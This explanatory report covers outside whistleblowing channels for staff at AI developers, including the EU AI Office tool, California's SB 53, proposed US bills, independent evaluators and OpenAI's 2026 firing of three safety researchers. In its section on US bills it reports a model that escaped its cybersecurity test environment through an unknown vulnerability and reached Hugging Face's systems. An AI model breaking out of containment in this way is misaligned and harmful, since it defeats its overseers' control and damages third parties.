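# Independent reporting channels and support organizations for AI insiders

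## What outside reporting channels are and why AI insiders might need them

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their models for dangerous abilities and keep much of what they learn private. People who work there sometimes come to believe that their employer is hiding a danger, breaking a public promise or breaking the law. They can raise the concern with a manager, a compliance team or an internal hotline, or they can go outside the company. An outside channel is any route by which an insider can report to, or consult, someone who does not answer to the company. An insider is a current or former employee, a contractor or anyone else with inside knowledge of an AI developer. Outside channels include government offices, nonprofits, law firms, newspapers and encrypted submission tools, though they do quite different things for insiders.

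Whether a reporting channel counts as outside depends on who reads the report. A hotline hosted by an outside vendor is still an inside channel if the messages go to the company's compliance staff. A letter to the board is also inside, since directors owe their duties to the company. An evaluator the company has invited in is a harder case. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that one of the three researchers, fired in October 2026, said the company's reason was the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI denies that the firings were about speaking out. METR counts as outside even though OpenAI invited it in, because it does not answer to OpenAI.

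Suppose a model built by a developer with 2,000 staff gives a dangerous result in a safety test, and the company leaves that result out of its published safety report. Forty people had access to the result. Eight attended the meeting where the company decided to omit it, and one of them is worried. Some of the other seven may be worried too, but they may all keep quiet because the first to speak bears most of the risk (the first-mover problem).

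### Four roles

The worried attendee might want any of four things from an outsider:

- An adviser helps her judge the concern. Pre-disclosure advice is help of this kind that she gets before she passes on any confidential information.
- A lawyer tells her what the law allows and can represent her if the company comes after her.
- A carrier moves the message. A submission form or an encrypted drop box is a carrier, and so is a go-between who hands over an envelope.
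- A recipient is the person or body she wants the report to reach, and who may act on it, such as a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper.

Insiders can put themselves at risk by mistaking an adviser for a lawyer. AIWI, a nonprofit that helps AI insiders find the right support organization, warns people on its *Contact Hub* to leave out all details of their concern because the conversation is "not legally privileged" and could come out in later legal proceedings. Insiders can also lose time by mistaking a carrier for a recipient, since a file can sit in a drop box for months without anyone who has power over the company reading it.

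Some organizations fill more than one role. Psst, a nonprofit in AIWI's directory, offers consultations with lawyers and also runs an encrypted "safe" that matches similar reports. Someone who uses both is dealing with a lawyer in the consultation and a carrier of reports when using the safe, and different rules apply to each.

### Four kinds of safety

Whether it is safe to report also depends on four separate protections, and people have had each one without the other three. A source is anonymous if the recipient does not know who she is, and confidential if the recipient knows but promises not to tell. Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a lawyer and client from forced disclosure if they were made to get legal advice. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate.

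Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who leaked US government documents, had only anonymity to protect them. Of the 30 well-known whistleblowers Beri and Baker (2026) examined in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, four sought anonymity, and two of them, Manning and Winner, lost it. Both went to prison. How well anonymity protects the attendee depends on what she writes. If her report shows only that it came from somebody at the developer, there are 2,000 possible sources. Quoting the test result reduces that to 40, and describing the meeting reduces it to eight. The group of possible sources is called the anonymity set, and working out which member is the source is called deanonymization.

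Thomas Tamm, another of the four, had confidentiality rather than anonymity in the sense used here. The New York Times reporters he spoke to knew who he was and kept it to themselves. Confidentiality depends on the people who promise it keeping their word.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest example of attorney-client privilege. He resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and publicly criticized the company under his own name. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that the law professor Lawrence Lessig represented him and ten other OpenAI employees for free. Kokotajlo had neither anonymity nor confidentiality, and ordinary whistleblower laws gave him little protection because most of the risks he warned about were not illegal. But what he told Lessig to get legal advice was still privileged.

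LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency or to her own company. The protection applies even if she signs the report and copies in her boss. But the usual remedy is a lawsuit or an administrative complaint after she has been harmed, and she must then show that the harm was connected to her report. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost no one can prove that such a firing was retaliation.

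Anonymity, confidentiality and legal protection also each apply to a particular party. In July 2024, a complaint letter about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements was sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A whistleblower is anonymous to people who don't know their name and confidential to people who know it but keep it secret, so they can't be both to the same person. The phrase makes sense if the SEC did not know the names and somebody else, presumably a lawyer, did. A senator's office called the same people legally protected, which concerns what their employer may do to them.

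### The case for going outside, and the developers' answers

The best-known argument for outside reporting channels is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The argument rests on three premises: insiders see the risks first, internal channels can fail or be controlled by the people the complaint is about, and outsiders who learn of a danger can act on it. Developers have answers to all three, some of them good.

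Few people dispute that staff see trouble before the public does. The signatories wrote that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they know with governments, and none to share it with civil society. California's SB 53 has imposed transparency duties since 2025, but outsiders can't tell when a safety report is missing a result. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that some dangers may also arise long before release, while a company is using a model only internally. Whistleblowers in other industries are mostly insiders too. They made up at least 90% of Beri and Baker's sample, and the SEC puts the share among its own whistleblowers at 62%.

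Developers respond that staff can see a result without understanding it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context and that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is a fair point, because in the invented case the test itself may have been faulty, and the meeting may have dropped the result for that reason. Most of the forty people with access would see the alarming number but not the explanation. Mistaken reports take up the recipient's time as well as the company's. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. These figures don't give an error rate, since an award depends on a successful sanction, but they do show that the SEC has a lot of tips to sift through. The attendee's concern is better informed than most, because she heard the reasons for dropping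 the result and is still worried.

The evidence on whether internal routes fail is mixed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he sent the board a memo about weak security after a serious incident and received a formal warning from HR for it. When the company later fired him, he says, he heard that the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned again. The official reason was leaking. This is his account alone, and thezvi, who retells it, had seen no denial from OpenAI a week later. *Call on AI companies*, a 2025 post by AIWI, quotes an unnamed insider who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. AIWI campaigns on the issue and does not name the people it interviewed, so the post is better evidence that such distrust exists than of how common it is.

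Written policies are easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores eight developers on items worth up to 10 points each. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged just under 5, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, while the three Chinese companies scored at or near zero. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Staff can report and exchange messages anonymously through an Integrity Line. OpenAI forbids retaliation and acknowledges that staff may go to a government authority without telling the company first.

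Even so, the details show the limits of an internal channel. Transformer objected in December 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, the same people who would defend the company. Under the 2026 policy, the compliance team manages the line. When someone escalates a safety concern, that team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. OpenAI says explicitly that this is not a formal investigation. Suppose the invented developer had the same rules. Compliance could find nothing wrong with how the eight people met, considered the result and made a decision, without considering whether the published report misleads its readers. The attendee could instead allege misconduct, which includes breaking the law or intentionally breaking the company's AI safety policies. Investigators would then collect documents and interview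 those involved, but she would have to guess whether they would find against senior colleagues.

Developers can fairly reply that internal channels settle many problems nobody ever hears about. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported internally, and at least 83% ended up reporting to an external party. These figures show that people who report externally have often tried internal channels first. They don't measure how often internal channels work, because the sample comes from public lists of notable cases, which leave out complaints that a manager quietly fixed.

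Outsiders can sometimes act on what insiders tell them. Between 2010 and 2023, the SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties. In 2024, press coverage led OpenAI to drop exit terms that put departing staff's vested equity at risk unless they promised never to criticize the company. Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. In September 2026, US lawmakers called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher went public with fears of AI escaping human control, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Such calls are not binding, however, and a regulator with no rule to enforce may be able to do little about a report. In an example from LawAI, a company releases a model even though testers can coax it into helping someone make a bioweapon, and the release may break no law.

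Developers object most strongly to disclosures to outsiders who can act on them, because those outsiders can also do damage. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the right employee, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the 2024 letter, arguing that releasing confidential information "can be outright dangerous". He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff reserved a right to disclose. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also notes that extending whistleblower protections to contractors may require developers to set up additional reporting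 channels and legal frameworks.

Most of this is a reason not to publish, but much less of it applies to a private report to someone bound to keep secrets. William Saunders, who signed the letter, distinguishes trade secrets, meaning technical information that would let another organization replicate a system, from the much larger body of information that is merely not public. The larger category includes the fact that a dangerous result exists and that the developer left it out of its report. The exact prompts that produced the result are more sensitive, but the attendee could leave them out of a first report. US law already draws a similar line. Since 2016, people have had immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

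### What the 2024 letter asked for

The signatories asked companies to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organization with relevant expertise. In return, they accepted that once an adequate process existed, employees should use it before going to the public. Saunders adds in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that a report should reach all three at the same time. His example of a bad channel is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing concern quiet. He would also require the independent organization to protect the information it receives. It might say publicly only that it had received several concerns about some issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

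Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, both of which are inside the company. Simultaneous delivery would matter a great deal to the worried attendee, because the people who chose to omit the result could not stop her report on its way. The word "verifiably" would also matter to her. OpenAI now assures staff that it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, but employees have to take the company's word for that. The signatories wanted something employees could check for themselves.

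## Reporting to a government authority

A regulator can do things that a journalist or a nonprofit cannot, such as ordering a company to hand over its test records. But some government offices have no such power, and some have no duty to keep a source's name secret, so an insider needs to know what kind of office she is writing to before she sends anything. A competent recipient is an authority that passes five tests:

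- The law lets the insider give it the information and protects her when she does.
- Its staff have the technical skill to tell a dangerous model from a faulty test.
- It can investigate without the company's consent, for example by demanding documents.
- It has a duty to protect the identity of the source.
- It does not depend on the company for money, access or goodwill.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, uses the similar phrase "competent authority" more narrowly, to mean a national body that a member state has designated to receive reports. A designated body passes the first test but may fail the second, because a government can designate an office where nobody has read a model evaluation.

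An authority may also be able to act on one report but do almost nothing about another. The SEC has subpoena power and a legal duty to protect its sources, and *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) puts its whistleblower awards at more than $2.2 billion since 2012. But its job is to police what companies tell investors. In the invented case of the developer that leaves a dangerous test result out of its safety report, the SEC could act if the omission misled shareholders, but it could do little about the danger itself.

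### The European AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In November 2025 it opened an online reporting tool for people who work in or with those companies. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), no other regulator in the world had a channel specifically for AI. AIWI advised the office while it drafted the tool's policies, so its praise is not independent.

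The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission's examples, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), include current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. Insiders can also use the tool from outside the EU, for example from San Francisco.

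People without a professional connection have a separate form with a confusingly similar name, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. It requires a name and contact details, so an insider who uses it by mistake gives up her anonymity.

If the attendee picks the right one, she can write her report in any official EU language, attach any documents she has and leave out her name. The tool gives her a secure inbox where she can follow the report's progress and answer questions while staying anonymous. Without the inbox, the office would have no way to ask her which test she meant. Three designated staff members receive all reports and need her consent to share identifying information with third parties.

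The office has also set itself deadlines, which Pingen (2026) lists in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the sender within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI notes that the office adopted the directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily, which no EU-level body had done before, but adds that outsiders cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

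Insiders can use the tool to report possible breaches of the AI Act, as well as other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. They don't need proof. The office can enforce only the AI Act, and it refers cases outside its remit to national authorities.

The attendee's concern probably falls within them. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Leaving a result out of a public report may not break that rule by itself. The omission looks worse if the company also left the result out of the documents it owes the AI Office, or did nothing about the danger. The directive helps her because it also covers attempts to conceal a breach and conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Her case for protection would be weaker if the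 company had only used the model internally. Koivula and Koch say in an online guide to the directive that it is unclear whether reporting risks that arise only from internal use qualifies for protection.

The AI Office has much more technical expertise than most regulators. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that it has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises it.

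For the tool's first eight months, the office could receive reports but could not open a formal investigation into a model provider. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to do so, and it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. These conversations with the company carry a risk for the source. If an official asks about one missing test result that forty people knew about, the company learns that one of them has probably talked. The official could avoid this by asking for every result of the same type.

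Nobody outside the Commission seems to know how many people have used the tool. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after the new powers took effect, lists it among the office's monitoring tools but does not include the number of reports. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that insiders distrust the tool, have never heard of it, or had been waiting for legal protection.

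### Protection against retaliation since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, insiders who used the tool had confidentiality but no dependable legal protection. The Commission warned them that the law would not protect them if their employer retaliated over a breached non-disclosure agreement. The exceptions were reports about AI that also concerned product safety, consumer protection or privacy, which the directive already covered. AIWI argued that the whole AI Act is a product safety law and that every report under it therefore already qualified, but the Commission did not adopt that reading.

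The legal basis for the change is one sentence in the AI Act, which applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay parts of the Act, but the date for whistleblower protection did not change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the final text postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the general starting date unchanged. The article does not list whistleblower protection among the delays.

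An insider now qualifies for protection if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the directive's scope, even if she was wrong. She does not have to complain inside the company first, and reporting to an EU body such as the AI Office counts the same as reporting to a national authority. She still qualifies if she reports anonymously and the company later identifies her. The directive also covers contractors, job applicants, former staff, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer because of her report. Once she shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected.

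Directives work through national law, so how well the rules protect an insider depends partly on where she works. Every member state has passed a whistleblower statute, but the Commission found in 2024 that several fell short on scope or on protection from retaliation, and Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act. Before the AI Office's tool existed, they thought national authorities would probably offer the strongest protection, since those authorities could pass a case on to Brussels. But some of them refuse anonymous reports, and Ireland had not yet named an authority for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote.

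The other gap, which affects most people at the leading developers, is that the employment relationship has to fall under EU law. Koivula and Koch explain that this includes people who work in the EU on a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere on an EU one, whatever their citizenship. The directive does not protect a French citizen who works in San Francisco on a Californian contract. The attendee in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same report as a colleague in Paris and get the same inbox, but only the colleague could rely on the directive if the company fired her. AIWI points out that an American may be able to get protection by filing a separate report with the SEC, provided the information shows that the company misled shareholders. It advises talking to a lawyer before making either report.

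### California's SB 53

Most of the companies that build the most capable models have their headquarters in California. In September 2025 the state's governor signed SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections specifically for people who work on frontier AI. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Whether the law protects a particular person depends on their job, what they report and whom they tell.

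A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but not a product manager who happens to see the results, or a contractor.

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone in the company with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include newspapers, nonprofits, or foreign regulators, so SB 53 does not protect a report made only to the European AI Office.

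The law covers information about violations of SB 53, which among other things bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also covers information about specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety that result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

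The list of pathways leaves out some obvious dangers. Writing about a draft of the bill, LawAI gave the example of a model that gives excellent advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Such attacks might kill hundreds of people, but conventional explosives are not on the list. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that lawmakers drop such lists and protect warnings about any sufficiently large danger, however it arises.

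Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The draft that LawAI examined supports the point about eligibility, since it covered employees and contractors at frontier companies in general, while the final law covers only employees with responsibility for risk. The final law did lower the threshold for harm from more than 100 people to more than 50, but this doesn't help the people it excludes.

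The attendee's protection therefore depends largely on her job. If she runs safety tests and the missing result concerns biological weapons, SB 53 protects a report to the Attorney General. If she was at the meeting to plan the product launch, she has to rely instead on the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. SB 53 has made that older law more useful, because a misleading safety report can now be a violation. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that the omission broke the law, not just that the model is dangerous.

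The Attorney General does well on some of the five tests. The office can investigate companies and seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but this is a trivial sum for a large AI developer. From 2027, it must also publish anonymized information each year about the reports it has reviewed from covered employees, which is more than the European office has promised. However, it may lack technical skill. Ganz and Koch name attorneys general among the authorities that need AI experts on staff or on call, and warn that the response to reports may be weak without them.

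### Bills before the US Congress

Sayidali and colleagues point out that the US has no single federal whistleblower law. Government employees have protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Private-sector employees have it only in particular fields, such as railroads and food safety, and AI is not one of them.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would bring AI companies under a similar standard. Staff could report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report violations of law, and security weaknesses that might let a foreign state or a criminal steal a model. They could go to an appropriate government official or to someone inside the company, and no contract could take away that right.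 Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably would not protect warnings about highly speculative future harms.

A recent incident shows how much this standard differs from California's. While OpenAI was testing a model's cybersecurity skills, the model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned a government body. Under current law, it is unclear whether she would have been protected. California's SB 53 would have required her to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company might cause neither. Grassley's bill would have required only that the danger be substantial and specific.

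In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Their version also covers contractors, whom SB 53 does not protect. On 17 November, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Congress was expected to take up the defense bill in the session after the elections. The amendment will have no effect unless negotiators keep it in the final text.

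The Great American AI Act is a much broader proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Its whistleblower protections, like those in Grassley's bill, would cover reports both inside and outside the company. Sayidali and colleagues welcome these protections but rank them below Grassley's. The draft would also block state AI laws for three years, so a Californian insider might gain a federal protection but lose part of SB 53, depending on which state laws the final text blocked.

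The draft's prospects are unclear. In July, Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger proposal. The sponsors' summary concentrates on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), and it is uncertain whether the bill includes the whistleblower provisions. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

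If one of these bills passed, AI staff would still face some of the same pressures. Ganz and Koch's guide, which AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment published in July 2026, describes what a complete law would contain. Koch founded AIWI, helped advise the EU on its tool and co-wrote two of the other analyses discussed above, so much of the expert commentary comes from a small group of people. The guide's recommendations are still specific enough to judge on their merits.

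Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported data, and roughly half of that is equity. Ganz and Koch therefore want the law to say expressly that a fired whistleblower can recover lost shares. They also want temporary permission to stay for foreign staff, who could otherwise lose their visa along with their job and have to fight the case from abroad. Finally, they want the law to protect warnings that people give as part of their normal duties. Otherwise, a company could argue that a safety tester who reported a dangerous result was only doing her job and so was not a whistleblower.

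One proposal would change the burden of proof. The employee would first have to show that her report contributed to how the company treated her. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. If the company punished her within 90 days of the report, the law would presume retaliation. The OpenAI executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch would have been in a much stronger position under this rule, if her objection counted as a protected report.

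### A reporting line at a government AI institute

A right to tell "an appropriate government official" about a dangerous model is worth little if no official has the job of listening, and none of the federal proposals solves this problem. LawAI recommends that any federal law set up a formal process for receiving AI reports, through either a hotline or a designated office. The Federal Railroad Safety Act is one of several laws that already direct an agency to create a way for people to report security problems.

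The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the UK government's AI Security Institute both look like natural homes for such an office. Both employ people who test advanced models for dangerous abilities, so they would meet the requirement for technical skill more easily than an attorney general would. If the attendee sent the missing result to either one, someone there could probably tell whether the company had good reason to leave it out.

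The institutes do less well on the other tests. Both have relied on voluntary agreements with developers to get early access to models. If an institute confronts a company with a leaked result, the company may be slower to share its next model. An institute that relies on voluntary access also can't force a company to produce its records.

LawAI suggested giving the task to whichever agency already collected safety information from developers. At the time, that was the Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate part of the Commerce Department from CAISI. LawAI reasoned that such an agency would already know how to handle sensitive information about AI. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would be an obvious place to add a duty to receive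 reports and protect the people who send them.

It is uncertain whether either institute currently accepts reports from insiders, and a general contact address does not show that it does. Before sending anything, an insider or her lawyer would need to ask whether the institute may receive the information, whether it must keep her name secret and whether it would tell the developer. British law protects workers most readily when they report to a "prescribed person", a body on an official list, and sets stricter conditions for most other disclosures outside the company. If the UK institute is not on the list, its technical expertise would not give her the protection that comes with reporting to a prescribed person.

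### Arguments for and against relying on governments

The main argument for reporting to a government is that it can act on what it learns. A regulator with the right powers can demand a company's test records and compare them with the report, while a nonprofit would have to rely on what the insider managed to bring. LawAI suggests that an official channel could also ease companies' worries about trade secrets, particularly if it were the only route the law protected. But that restriction would be bad for insiders, who would have no other protected route if the office did nothing.

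Whistleblower laws also place little burden on companies. Bullock and Arnold observe that Grassley's bill would only require companies not to retaliate, and that even commentators who usually oppose AI regulation have reacted well to such bills. But a law that only protects whistleblowers gives the authority nothing to enforce, and Ganz and Koch call an agency with the power to act as important as protection. The European system is the strongest of those described here in this respect, because the same office receives the report and enforces duties on the developer.

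Governments are slow, however. The European AI Office may take fourteen working days to decide whether it is responsible for a case, and three to six months to report what it has done in response. A company could release the attendee's model long before then. Under EU law, someone who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public may go straight to the press and keep her protection, though countries have implemented this exception differently. Ganz and Koch do not recommend a similar rule for the US because it would be unprecedented there.

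Political control is a harder problem, because the authorities that receive reports answer to politicians. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which wants to promote European AI as well as police it, and the commissioner who speaks for the office in parliament is the Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty. California's Attorney General is an elected official in a state whose economy depends heavily on technology companies. Federal agencies follow the president's priorities, and LawAI's choice of agency already depended on whether the Trump administration would keep reporting rules inherited from Biden. An office that welcomes reports this year could lose its budget or turn to other subjects next year, and it would still hold the names of the people who wrote to it.

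Ganz and Koch propose protecting reports to several authorities, including attorneys general, regulators, the police and members of Congress, so that no single one can suppress a complaint. This is sensible, but each additional recipient adds people who could reveal the source. An insider who wants to limit that risk could start with one authority and approach a second only if the first does nothing.

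Sending reports to different authorities helps least when the government is the customer. Suppose the attendee were concerned that her company had hidden a flaw in a model it was selling to the military. The EU directive leaves national security to the member states and excludes most reports about defense procurement. A US agency would have the legal power to investigate, but it would be part of the government buying the model.

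## Reporting to an independent body outside government

An insider who trusts neither her employer nor the government may want to report to an organization independent of both. A newspaper fits that description, but the people who have proposed an independent body for AI want an expert organization that can assess a report privately before deciding what to do with it.

A support organization serves the insider and helps her whether or not she reports, while an independent body has to judge her report and may decide that she is wrong. An evaluator such as METR tests a company's models or reviews its safety work with the company's permission. It doesn't answer to the company, but the company controls what it sees and how long it has access. METR would become an independent body in the sense used here if insiders at any developer could report to it and no developer could take that right away.

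### Who would appoint it, pay for it and act on its findings

The best-known proposal is the 2024 open letter's call for an independent organization to receive reports, alongside the board and regulators. The signatories did not specify who would appoint it, fund it or act on its findings.

A developer that appointed its own body could pick a friendly one, or replace one that took an awkward report seriously. Several developers could instead appoint a body jointly, so that no single company could dismiss it. A legislature could also name the body in law and let it run itself, though the body would then owe its position to politicians.

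In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Later that month, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which does not make it a legal duty. Under both arrangements, the company picks the auditor or evaluator, and employees gain no right to report to them.

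Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access to models and free use of them. An independent body that followed METR's example would need donors or public grants, and its funders might have interests of their own. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, which would make the body less dependent on any one of them, but they would have little reason to keep paying for a body that embarrassed them.

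The 2024 signatories' proposal partly solves the problem of who would act, because the same report would also go to a regulator. The regulator would have legal power to add to the body's expertise. If the regulator did nothing, the body would have to rely mainly on publicity. Saunders suggested a general public warning, which could work if several people had reported. But if the worried attendee were the only person to report, even a vague statement about missing test results could let the company narrow the source to the eight people at the meeting.

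### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR during its audit of the incident.

OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken the trust their work required. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company later said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. Chan quotes the company's denial that the firings had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*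 (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they never dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. But the three had different jobs, and their accounts of what happened differ too:

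- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. He says that he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
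- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting, and IT had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

By Wang's own account, her dismissal was not about contact with outside groups. All three deny being the source of a September article in The Information about new models that would be harder to monitor.

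OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings or said what information each person mishandled, who received it, or which rule each person broke. The researchers mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo, but they say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, so they could not answer it. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct, inconvenient contacts, or both. The two accounts could both be largely true, because someone whose job is to talk to METR can still share information with METR without permission.

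*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) takes the researchers' side. It notes that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord. It also reports that OpenAI told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If this is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the company's denial, but Balesni is the source, and Koch founded AIWI. The timing is weaker evidence, since an investigation that ended that week could have begun well before the accord.

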